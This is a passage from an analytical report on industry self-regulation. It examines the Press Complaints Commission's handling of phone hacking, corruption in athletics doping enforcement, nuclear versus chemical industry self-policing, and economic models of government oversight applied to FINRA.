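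The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) handled complaints against British newspapers from 1991. Newspapers joined and paid voluntarily. According to the magazine Prospect, its ten lay members outnumbered its seven editors. The Leveson Inquiry's *The Press Complaints Commission and Its Effectiveness*, part of a judge's 2012 report to the government, still concluded that the PCC was not independent. Senior industry figures on a separate funding board negotiated its budget and appointed its chair. The board pointed out that it had never refused a request for extra money, but the judge thought this missed the point, because the PCC's officials knew who paid them and how hard it would be to ask for more.

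Nobody knows how many journalists were breaking the rules, partly because when the PCC settled a complaint by mediation, it did not record whether the newspaper had broken the code. The Leveson Inquiry's *Conclusions and Recommendations for Future Regulation of the Press* found that the PCC had left no authoritative picture of how often or where breaches occurred.

In 2003 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, raided a private detective who sold personal information, in an investigation called Operation Motorman. In 2006 the Commissioner reported that 305 journalists had been among the detective's customers, and a table in the Commissioner's second report that year ranked newspapers by the number of probably illegal purchases. Sir Christopher Meyer, chairman of the Press Complaints Commission (PCC), did not call in any of the editors. He said he was waiting for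 "the beef", meaning proof against particular journalists. He made speeches on the subject and the PCC issued guidance, but the guidance contained no warning about what newspapers had been doing.

Phone hacking, or listening to other people's voicemail, followed a similar course. In January 2007 a court jailed Clive Goodman, a reporter at the *News of the World*, and the private detective Glenn Mulcaire. The judge said that Mulcaire had dealt with others at the paper. The PCC questioned the new editor, who had arrived from New York only weeks earlier, but not Andy Coulson, who had been editor at the time of the hacking. It said that Coulson had resigned and no longer answered to it, though in an earlier case it had questioned two journalists after their newspaper dismissed them. It then reported that there was no evidence of wrongdoing beyond the two convicted men. Meyer wrote to the head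 of the funding board that the report had been well received, "effectively killing the case as an issue in Westminster and Whitehall".

In July 2009 the *Guardian* revealed that the *News of the World*'s owner had paid a large sum to settle a hacking claim by the head of the footballers' union. The evidence included a transcript of hacked messages in an email headed "for Neville", which suggested that Goodman was not the only person at the paper involved. The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) looked again but never asked the newspaper for documents. In November it announced, in *PCC report on phone message tapping allegations published* (2009), that it had found no evidence that the newspaper had materially misled it. The full report added that the *Guardian*'s stories "did not quite live up to the dramatic billing they were initially given". The *Guardian*'s editor resigned from the committee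 that wrote the newspapers' code. David Cameron later testified that he had relied partly on the PCC's reports when deciding to employ Coulson.

Tina Weaver of the *Sunday Mirror* was one of the seven editors on the PCC in 2009. *Prospect* reports that a judge later found she had herself been involved in hacking.

It is unclear how much of this was shielding and how much was weakness. Baroness Buscombe, who chaired the PCC in 2009, told the inquiry that it had no power to investigate crime and had exceeded its remit by trying. She also said she had never been comfortable putting her name to the report (Cooper, 2012, *Buscombe "regrets" PCC phone hacking report*). Everyone agrees that the newspaper misled the PCC, but the PCC could have said that it was unable to find out the truth. The Leveson Inquiry criticised it for clearing the newspaper without the evidence to do so. Meyer's letter is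 the best evidence of motive. It shows that he valued the 2007 report for taking the pressure off self-regulation, though not that he knew about the hacking.

A *Guardian* reporter, a solicitor acting for victims and a few politicians kept pursuing the subject. In July 2011 the *Guardian* reported that the *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. Within a week the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) had withdrawn its 2009 report, the prime minister had said the PCC had failed, and the *News of the World* had closed.

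#### What replaced the PCC

The Leveson Inquiry recommended a new regulator independent of both politicians and the press. As Street explains, a recognition body set up by law would check that the regulator met the required standards. The industry had proposed its own plan, under which newspapers would sign five-year contracts and an industry funding body would decide the budget. The inquiry rejected this plan because it left the industry with too much control.

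Most large newspapers nevertheless joined a body that grew out of that plan, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in 2014. The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* did not. Serving editors no longer rule on complaints, and IPSO can fine a newspaper up to £1 million. It has never applied for recognition. In its first ten years it fined nobody and opened no formal standards investigations. Newspapers may have behaved better in those years, but IPSO's record of penalties is not evidence that they did, since the PCC's would have looked much the same. In 2024 Parliament repealed a law, never brought into force, that would have exposed newspapers outside a recognised regulator to higher legal costs.

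### Athletics and the price of silence

The International Association of Athletics Federations (IAAF), now called World Athletics, governs track and field. Its members are national federations, which elect its president. In 2011 it faced a growing number of suspicious blood records from Russian athletes, which it had found itself using a new method called the biological passport. The passport tracks an athlete's blood over several years and can reveal doping even when tests find no drug.

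Liliya Shobukhova, a Russian marathon runner with such a record, paid about €450,000 to have her case covered up, and ran in the 2012 Olympics. This is close to the bargain in Núñez and colleagues' model, where a body investigates, finds fraud and takes payment to conceal it. She was banned anyway in 2014, and got €300,000 back through a company in Singapore. Nobody could have enforced the deal in court, but the refund left a bank record for investigators to find.

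The IAAF's treasurer, Valentin Balakhnichev, was also president of the Russian athletics federation. The scheme involved him, IAAF president Lamine Diack, Diack's son, Diack's legal adviser, and the head of the IAAF's anti-doping department.

#### How many athletes were doping

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets doping rules for all sports, commissioned a survey of athletes at two competitions in 2011, the world championships in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. More than 2,000 answered on tablet computers. Ulrich and colleagues published the survey as *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018).

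The survey's design protected athletes who told the truth. Each athlete thought of somebody's birthday. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past twelve months. Nobody else knew the birthday, so a "yes" could not show that an athlete had doped.

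The researchers could still estimate the total. Of 300 athletes, about 100 would get the birthday question, and about 50 of those would say yes. If 137 of the 300 say yes, the other 87 must come from the 200 who were asked about doping, which makes 43.5%. In general, if *y* is the share who say yes, the estimated share who doped is

1.5 × (*y* − 1/6).

The published estimates of doping were 43.6% at the world championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games. At the same events, 0.5% and 3.6% of drug-test samples were positive.

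Dopers who distrusted the method and answered "no" would make the estimate too low. Athletes who tapped an answer at random would pull it towards 50%. But if the true figure at the world championships were 20%, almost four in five athletes would have had to answer at random to produce the estimate of 43.6%, which seems unlikely.

A second survey of the same athletes gives a better reason for doubt. They read several statements, only one of them about doping, and reported how many were true. Petróczi, who had worked on the first survey, and colleagues published the results in *Hidden figures* (2022), which put doping at about 21% at the world championships and 11% at the Pan-Arab Games, with wide margins of error. The two methods gave very different results, especially for the Pan-Arab Games, so the 44% figure is not settled. Even the lower figure for the world championships is about forty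 times the rate of positive tests. Part of that gap has an innocent explanation, because a test detects what is in the body on one day and the survey asked about a whole year.

The researchers had survey results by 2013, when the *New York Times* reported early figures, but they needed the IAAF's agreement to publish. The IAAF said it doubted the method and denied suppressing the work. A committee of the British Parliament put a draft online in 2015, and the journal article appeared in 2017. The later results suggest that the IAAF's doubts had some merit, but it could have published those doubts alongside the survey.

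#### Who exposed the payments

Vitaly Stepanov, who had worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, had been writing to WADA about Russian doping since 2010. WADA had little power to investigate at the time, and one of its staff eventually put him in touch with a German television journalist, Hajo Seppelt. Stepanov's wife Yuliya, a runner who had doped, secretly recorded coaches and other athletes. Seppelt's documentary aired in December 2014 and also reported Shobukhova's payment.

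WADA then appointed an independent commission under its former president Dick Pound. In January 2016 the commission reported that corruption was "embedded" in the IAAF and not just the work of a few rogue individuals. French police had already arrested Diack. In September 2020 a Paris court convicted him of corruption over payments to delay or hide the cases of 23 Russian athletes, and sentenced him to four years in prison, two of them suspended. It also convicted five others, including his son and Balakhnichev, neither of whom attended the trial.

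In 2017 the IAAF handed its doping cases to a new Athletics Integrity Unit with its own board and investigators, though World Athletics still provides most of the money. The unit has pursued people whom a timid body would have left alone. Its case against Christian Coleman, the reigning 100 metres world champion, led to a ban in 2020. It also charged senior Russian officials over forged documents meant to excuse a high jumper who had missed drug tests. In October 2025 it banned Ruth Chepngetich, who held the women's marathon world record, for three years. These cases are better evidence of the unit's willingness to act than a long list of little-known offenders would be, because each one brought the sport bad publicity. They don't show how much doping the unit still misses.

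### The warning signs

| | Nasdaq dealers | British newspapers | Athletics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the wrongdoing was | Over 80% of domestic National Market stocks fitted the convention | Unknown; 305 journalists bought information from one detective | Perhaps 21% to 44% of athletes at the 2011 world championships |
| What the body knew | Committee discussion in 1990, memo to management in 1992 | Told of illegal data purchases from 2003; hints of wider hacking from 2007 | Its own blood records, from 2011 |
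| What it did | Left the matter to a trade association, later attacked the research | Cleared the newspaper twice | Senior officials took money to delay or hide cases |
| Who broke the arrangement | Two academics, then government investigators | A reporter, a solicitor and a few politicians | Whistleblowers and a journalist, then French police |
| What replaced it | Separate regulatory subsidiary, later FINRA | IPSO, still funded by newspapers | Athletics Integrity Unit |

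Wrongdoing was widespread in at least two of these industries. This fits the idea that punishment weakens once enough members are guilty, but three cases are too few to test it.

All three bodies opened few cases against the members who mattered most to them. A low count means little by itself, but it becomes suspicious when an independent measure of wrongdoing is many times higher, as with the athletes' survey, or when the count jumps as soon as someone else starts investigating, as the NASD's did in 1995. It also helps to check whom a body disciplines. The NASD put its effort into disciplining firms that its dealers disliked.

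Each body or its leaders also attacked the accusers. In 2015, when journalists published an analysis of leaked blood tests, Sebastian Coe, then an IAAF vice-president and soon to be its president, called it "a declaration of war on my sport". An honest body will sometimes dispute a bad accusation, and Pound's commission later accepted that such readings were not proof of doping. But the NASD showed that it was protecting its members when it set out to discredit the professors without first investigating whether they were right. Its own executive had described the same pattern two years earlier.

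Suppressed or missing data may be the easiest sign of shielding to check for before a scandal breaks. A reader can ask whether a body publishes the number of breaches it finds and whether its research contracts let it block publication. The NASD had such a contract, the IAAF had a say over the survey, and the PCC never compiled figures on breaches.

Offenders' peers helped make decisions at all three bodies, but a lay majority does not ensure independence. The PCC had one, and in 2007 one of its lay members worried about calling newspapers to account because "we don't want to alienate everybody". Who appoints the chair and who sets the budget probably matter more than the number of outside members.

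Another sign that a body is shielding its members is an inquiry that could not have found anything. The PCC asked a newcomer what had happened before he arrived, requested no documents, and then reported that it had seen no evidence. When a report clears a member, the first things to check are whom the investigators questioned and what records they requested.

These signs come from famous scandals, which limits how reliable they are. The sample leaves out bodies that shielded their members without getting caught, as well as bodies that did their job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one body in five shields its members, that 90% of those open few cases, and that half of the honest ones do too. Of 100 bodies, 18 would be shielding with few cases and 40 would be honest with few cases, so a body with few cases would have an 18 in 58, or about 31%, chance of shielding its members. That would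 justify a closer look but fall far short of proof.

The sample is also skewed toward misconduct that people outside these bodies could expose. Nasdaq's prices were public, hacking victims could sue, and a marathon runner had proof of a bank transfer. The same conduct could go on for much longer in an industry where outsiders cannot see prices, victims do not know they have been harmed, and insiders have signed confidentiality agreements.

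## Why nuclear operators policed one another better than chemical companies did

American nuclear operators and chemical companies each began to police themselves after a disaster turned the public against their whole industry. The nuclear operators' body earned a reputation for being tough on its members. The chemical companies' programme promised higher standards than the law required, but its members' plants polluted at least as much as similar plants owned by non-members.

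### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Executives later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, that within two months many of them had seen that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

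On paper, INPO has the same conflict of interest as the NASD had. Most of its directors are chief executives of the companies it inspects, and those companies fund it according to how many reactors they own. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. At the time, INPO covered 26 companies with 104 reactors at 66 sites.

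INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site, and a week or two writing and reviewing its findings. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and avoided checklists, which encourage people to tick boxes. INPO matched industry salaries so that its inspectors would know as much as the people they inspected.

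INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them everyone's grades. About 40% of sites got a 1, 40% to 50% got a 2, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

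The grades also affected what companies paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, covers damage at the plants. Its staff could read the grades at INPO's office, and it charged well-rated sites less. No company had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had found equally good oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

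INPO cannot legally close a plant, but the NRC can. The NRC also runs its own inspections, so it does not depend on INPO to find problems. The two met four times a year, and INPO told the NRC when it found serious problems at a plant.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

The commission considered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania a turning point for INPO's authority. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep at work. A year later they concluded that performance was still declining. In January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chairman of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, that standards were "unacceptably low", according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group.

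In June 1986 the NRC also proposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of operators' errors and complained of their complacency. Neither the penalty nor INPO's letters fixed the plant. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to stop running the reactors, after NRC investigators confirmed early information about the case, as the agency's executive director recounted in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988).

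INPO then bypassed the managers. In January 1988 Pate wrote to a special committee of the company's board, and INPO asked for the letter to be made public. He called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed a major breakdown in its management. The company's president resigned on 3 February, according to testimony by Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Later that year the NRC imposed what its chairman called the largest civil penalty ever for a utility (NRC, 1988).

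At Peach Bottom, INPO looked for the problem, found it early and told the company bluntly, which none of the three bodies in the previous section did. But its private warnings failed for more than two years, and the company's president left only after the regulator had closed the plant and INPO had made its criticism public. The case is good evidence that a self-regulatory body can confront a member, but it gives little reason to think that peer pressure alone is enough to make the member change.

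### A chemical programme without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada. American members ratified it in 1989, and all of them had to adopt it.

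Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they set no limits on pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress each year and sent the results to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

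King and Lenox attributed the lack of penalties in the chemical industry's programme partly to antitrust law, though Pitofsky saw no reason for associations to give up penalties. The programme did use peer pressure, with executives from leading firms pressing laggards at industry meetings, much as nuclear executives did.

Outsiders had trouble learning what members were doing. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 facilities and asked nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014).

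### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

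After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. The gap was smaller when King and Lenox compared individual plants instead of firms, at roughly 13 points for non-members and 6 for members. Members also improved more slowly relative to others in the same line of business, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed for lasting differences between firms.

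The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that had nothing to do with membership.

#### Which firms joined

A programme that cannot expel anyone may attract the firms with the most to hide, a problem economists call adverse selection. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) treats this as one of the main challenges for self-regulation, drawing on earlier studies that include his 2003 work with Jennifer Nash. Membership can make a careless firm look careful and give it something to cite in its defence after an accident.

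King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to join. Their estimates imply that a firm with average characteristics had roughly a 3% chance of being a member in 1990. The chance was about 5% for a firm whose emissions were one standard deviation higher for its size and products, and about 9% for one that was a standard deviation larger or in a sector a standard deviation dirtier. There was no later rush of dirty firms to join or of clean firms to leave. The programme therefore mainly attracted large companies and those in dirty sectors, and to a lesser extent poor performers.

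This makes the comparison with non-members harder to interpret, because firms that find pollution difficult to cut may have joined hoping for help. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001.

The method relies on companies joining the programme with all their plants. If local regulators in New Jersey press a company to clean up its plant there, the company has more reason to join, and its plant in Louisiana joins too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If many plants brought in by pressure elsewhere do worse than similar non-members, the programme is a more likely cause than the plants' own problems.

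On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals around four years of progress. Joining may have reduced the outside pressure on firms, leading them to make less effort.

The method would overstate the harm if companies responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, and understate it if they took cleaner techniques there. The estimated size of the harm also varies between analyses. In an earlier draft that covered fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found increases of 7% to 9% in toxic air pollution relative to plant size in some versions of the analysis and no clear effect in others. They did not find that the programme reduced pollution on average in either the draft or the later paper,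 and that conclusion is more reliable than any particular figure for the damage.

### Accidents and outside certification

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. Their 2013 paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. A simpler method that matched similar plants gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. Li and colleagues found no significant benefit between 1995 and 2010, and suggested that the early gains had faded or that other firms had caught up.

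If the early reduction was real, it suggests that a programme without penalties can help where members already want to improve. An explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its workers and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people, who may not notice them.

From 2005 the association required every member to hire an accredited outside auditor, with the first round of certifications due by the end of 2007. According to a government report that King cited in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, his research with Lenox helped the programme fulfil its promise. But in a later study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no detectable effect on emissions when they compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996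 and 2010, before and after the change. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found none on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

The most likely explanation is what the auditors checked. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not hold it to any level of emissions. Certification also had less to add over time, because the law covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

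Certifying management systems may still work in other programs. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, an international environmental standard, cut emissions more than other plants. But those plants had chosen to be certified, while Responsible Care required certification of all its members.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. Without figures for similar non-members, nobody can tell how much of that fall the programme caused.

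### How good is the evidence for the nuclear body?

Researchers have tested the chemical programme much more rigorously than INPO. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known case for INPO, draws on more than a hundred interviews and describes a transformation in nuclear safety. Researchers can use interviews to learn how executives came to fear INPO's grades, but not to measure how many accidents the grades prevented. They also have no non-members to compare with members, because every operator belongs to INPO.

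The regulator may therefore deserve much of the credit. Nuclear plants changed their training, equipment and procedures after 1979, while the NRC was also watching them more closely. Rees himself called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", as King and Lenox note. But in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that the NRC had let serious safety issues go unresolved for years, that many observers thought the industry had captured it, and that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself. Peach Bottom shows that the NRC would act in an extreme case, but not that it dealt with slower problems affecting many plants at once.

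INPO's secrecy makes its record harder to judge. It shows a plant's assessment only to the company and shares the grades with other chief executives, but publishes neither. This secrecy may make operators more frank with inspectors, but outsiders cannot tell whether 80% to 90% of sites got a 1 or 2 because they were safe or because the graders were generous. The NRC's separate inspections only partly solve this problem. Despite this secrecy, INPO has an official role in explaining the industry's safety work, and it wrote a section of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026.

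INPO's success is therefore plausible but unmeasured, which matters to anyone who wants to copy it. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is much stronger.

### Conditions under which self-policing works

Four differences between the industries probably explain most of the contrast:

1. **One member's failure costs the others.** Nuclear companies share the cost of damage through their mutual insurer, and another meltdown could have threatened all their plants. Chemical companies shared a reputation, but one plant's routine emissions rarely hurt it. As King and Lenox observe, a trade association can also protect a reputation by changing what people think and leaving the pollution alone.
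2. **Someone measures all members in the same way.** INPO's teams graded every site on one scale. Chemical companies chose their own targets and marked their own work, even though the government's emissions data would have allowed a comparison.
3. **Members have something to fear.** A bad INPO grade could raise a company's insurance costs and end an executive's career. A chemical company could ignore the codes and stay, or leave and still enjoy many of the benefits of the association's lobbying, as Jennifer Nash points out.
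4. **A regulator can step in.** The NRC had its own inspectors and could close a plant. Chemical companies had regulators too, but none stood behind the Responsible Care codes in this way.

Executives in both industries shamed their peers, so shaming is not on the list. It was probably more effective in the nuclear industry because the executives present had all seen the same grades and knew what the NRC could do.

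Two industries are too few to show which condition matters most, especially because they differed in other ways. INPO had 26 companies to watch, while Responsible Care had about 160 in King and Lenox's data. Regulation also limited competition between electricity companies, so nuclear operators that spent more on safety had less reason to worry about cheaper rivals.

Electric utilities' handling of coal ash gives some further evidence for the fourth condition. The utilities opposed government rules on this toxic waste and relied on an industry group's voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. A regulator might have missed the weak dam too, but utilities' experience with INPO had not led them to manage coal ash safely when the government left it to them.

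## Using government pressure, and what FINRA's record shows

A government threat, such as the NRC's power to close a nuclear plant, can change what a self-regulatory body does even if the government never acts on it. Economists have worked out how this happens and when the threat stops working. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which some people now want to copy for AI developers, has a long record against which to check their theory.

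### Why a threat produces just enough enforcement

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory body that tries to make its members as well off as possible. Each member invests customers' money, and only that member knows how the investments turned out, so the member can report a poor result after a good one and keep the difference.

Customers can guard against this by letting the member keep part of a good result, so that lying isn't worth the risk, or by relying on someone to investigate a share of the poor results that members report. The more investigations there are, the smaller the reward has to be, so members prefer larger rewards to more investigations.

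An example with invented numbers makes the trade-off easier to see. It follows the equations as van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, restates them. An investment returns 100 or 60, with equal chances. A member who lies about a good result keeps 40, or nothing if an investigator checks. Members dislike risk, so 10 for certain is worth as much to them as an even chance of 40. If investigators check half of all poor reports, the customer must therefore let the member keep 10 of a good result. If they check a share *p*, the reward has to be

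40 × (1 − *p*)².

An investigation costs 20 if the body does it and 40 if the government does, because officials know the industry less well. Customers pay in either case. They have other uses for their money, with values spread evenly from 40 to 80, so some of them stay away if investing becomes too expensive.

| Who decides and who investigates | Poor reports checked | Member's reward for a good result | Average cost to a customer | Customers who invest |
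|---|---|---|---|---|
| The body, left alone | 11% | 32 | 17 | 57% |
| The government alone | 50% | 10 | 15 | 63% |
| The body, under threat from the government | 50% | 10 | 10 | 75% |
| Customers, using the body's investigators | 75% | 2.5 | 8.75 | 78% |

Left alone, the body checks about one poor report in nine. It doesn't stop checking altogether, because the reward would then be so large that too many customers would leave. Competition between members doesn't bring the reward down, because customers know that a member who offered to work for 20 while the body checked so few reports would gain by lying. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that control over enforcement gives members substantial market power even if they otherwise compete. In their model, unlike Núñez's, lax enforcement hurts customers through high fees, and nobody commits fraud because the fees are just large enough to keep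 members honest.

Now suppose the government can investigate too. It wants half of all poor reports checked and will make up any shortfall. If the body checks 11%, the government checks another 39%, so the member's reward falls to 10 whatever the body does. But the government's investigations cost twice as much, and the expense drives customers away. The body does better by checking 50% itself, which leaves the government nothing to check. It stops there, although customers would prefer 75%.

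The threat is only as strong as the government's willingness to investigate. If an official investigation cost 60 instead of 40, the government would want only a quarter of poor reports checked, and the body would check a quarter. At a cost of 80, the government would check none, and the body would go back to checking one in nine. Cutting an agency's inspectors or their expertise could therefore weaken an industry's self-regulatory body even if the body's rules stayed the same.

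Even a body that investigates diligently can leave customers worse off. Customers can discipline firms themselves by acting on members' reputations. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) compare this with investigations, which cost money but penalise only members who have cheated. They find that investigations by the members' own body can benefit members but harm customers, because the investigations replace some of the pressure customers would have applied.

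### When nobody can see how hard the body is looking

The hopeful result depends on the body committing to check half of the reports, and on the government seeing that commitment before deciding whether to step in. In practice, an agency may see a policy document in January and learn the following year, if ever, how many investigations took place.

van Koten examined what happens if the body can announce one level of checking and carry out another. In the example, the body would like to promise 50%, wait for the government to leave, and then check 11%. A government that expects this checks half of the reports itself. That is already more checking than members want, so the body does none. Customers pay 15 where they could have paid 10, and members lose customers, so both sides would be better off if the body could make a promise that the government believed. The result is the same if the government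 announces its plans first. In the version of this work that appeared in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*, van Koten (2021), in *Self-regulation and governmental oversight*, concludes that the government may have to oversee both the members and the body.

Laboratory experiments support both predictions. Van Koten and Ortmann (2016) tested the version in which the body moves first and found that participants behaved as DeMarzo and colleagues predicted. For the version without commitment, van Koten used twelve groups of six people, who chose levels of investigation from a short list, in neutral wording that never mentioned a regulator. These experiments show that people respond to the incentives when they are told the payoffs, but not whether a real industry believes a government's threat.

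Under Van Koten's fairly light remedy, an agency checks that the body carried out the policy it announced, and penalises it if it didn't. The agency would need to reopen some of the body's files to see whether its investigators could have found wrongdoing. Counting investigations would not be enough, because a body can run inquiries as feeble as the Press Complaints Commission's into phone hacking.

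Individual firms may also fail to keep their promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to policing their own compliance. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of penalties or already had a poor record.

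In the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, the threat is that the government will investigate, which is close to the heavy surveillance that helped here. The finding about threats therefore conflicts with their model less than it first appears to. A threat of penalties may instead lead firms to make promises mainly to stop the pressure. Regulators didn't choose at random which plants to threaten, so part of the difference may come from the plants themselves. The result for firms with poor records suggests that self-regulation may not reform the worst members of an industry.

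### What each government power can miss

A government can easily threaten to pass a law, and members know that the threat will probably fade once the scandal leaves the news. Britain's Parliament passed a law to push newspapers towards a recognised regulator, but the law never came into force. A power that is already in statute, with staff and a budget behind it, doesn't depend on lawmakers' continued interest.

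An agency can instead keep the power to review the body's decisions. Appeals will come only from members the body punished, because members it let off have no reason to appeal and customers may never learn that there was a decision. An agency that waits for appeals will therefore correct decisions that are too harsh but miss cases where the body shielded its members. To catch those, it has to pick cases for itself, including complaints that the body closed without action.

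The power to replace a self-regulatory body means little unless somebody else could do its work. From 1964 the SEC could regulate brokers who had not joined the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, and it came to supervise about 600 firms directly. Congress closed this programme in 1983 and made NASD membership compulsory (Peirce, 2015, *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*). The SEC had asked for the change because it did not think direct supervision was an efficient use of its resources. It may have been right, but the programme had also given it experience of doing the NASD's job. By 2013 FINRA had about 3,400 employees and a budget of nearly $1 billion. The SEC had roughly 4,000 employees and $1.3 billion, and it already had more than 25,000 firms of its own to oversee. A threat to take over FINRA's work would be hard to believe without a lot of new money from Congress.

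Prosecutors can bypass a self-regulatory body, as the French authorities did in athletics. They need evidence, however, and guilty members may respond by writing less down. The Justice Department's settlement with the Nasdaq dealers addressed this by requiring the firms to record some of their traders' calls. Another problem is that a heavier penalty makes a member willing to pay more for the body's silence, as in Núñez's bribery model.

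Industries can capture government agencies too, and an agency that approved a self-regulatory body's rules may be reluctant to expose that body's failure. The SEC admitted in 1996 that it shared responsibility for the Nasdaq market. A second authority with different interests, such as a prosecutor, therefore helps if it can act without the agency's permission.

### How FINRA works under the SEC

FINRA has most of the features a designer might ask for. Firms that deal in securities with the public must join it, so an unhappy member can't simply leave and stop paying fees. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), its board has 22 to 25 members. One seat belongs to the chief executive, ten to the industry, and the rest to the public. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker.

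The industry pays for nearly all of FINRA's work. Peirce lists about $900 million of revenue in 2013, including $415 million from regulatory fees on firms, branches, staff and trades, and $206 million from user fees for services such as registration and exams. Fines came to $60 million, or under 7%, and FINRA could spend them only on capital and regulatory projects, not on running costs. That restriction removes one reason to fine members unfairly, but also one reason to look for violations. In March 2026 the board approved the allocation of the previous year's fines, according to FINRA (2026). FINRA also had $1.7 billion of investments at the end of 2013, which should make it less afraid of losing any one firm's fees.

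Before FINRA changes a rule, it must file the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and approves or rejects it. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them. A member who contests a disciplinary charge goes before a panel, which at the time of Peirce's paper had one professional hearing officer and two industry representatives. The member can appeal to a council of 14 people, half of them from the industry, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC can also review a disciplinary case even if no one appeals.

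The SEC uses these powers unevenly. Its staff usually decide on FINRA's rules, so its commissioners seldom look closely at them. Most disciplinary cases end in settlements, and few reach the SEC. In a 2012 review cited by Peirce, the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, found that the SEC oversaw some of FINRA's operations regularly and others little or not at all.

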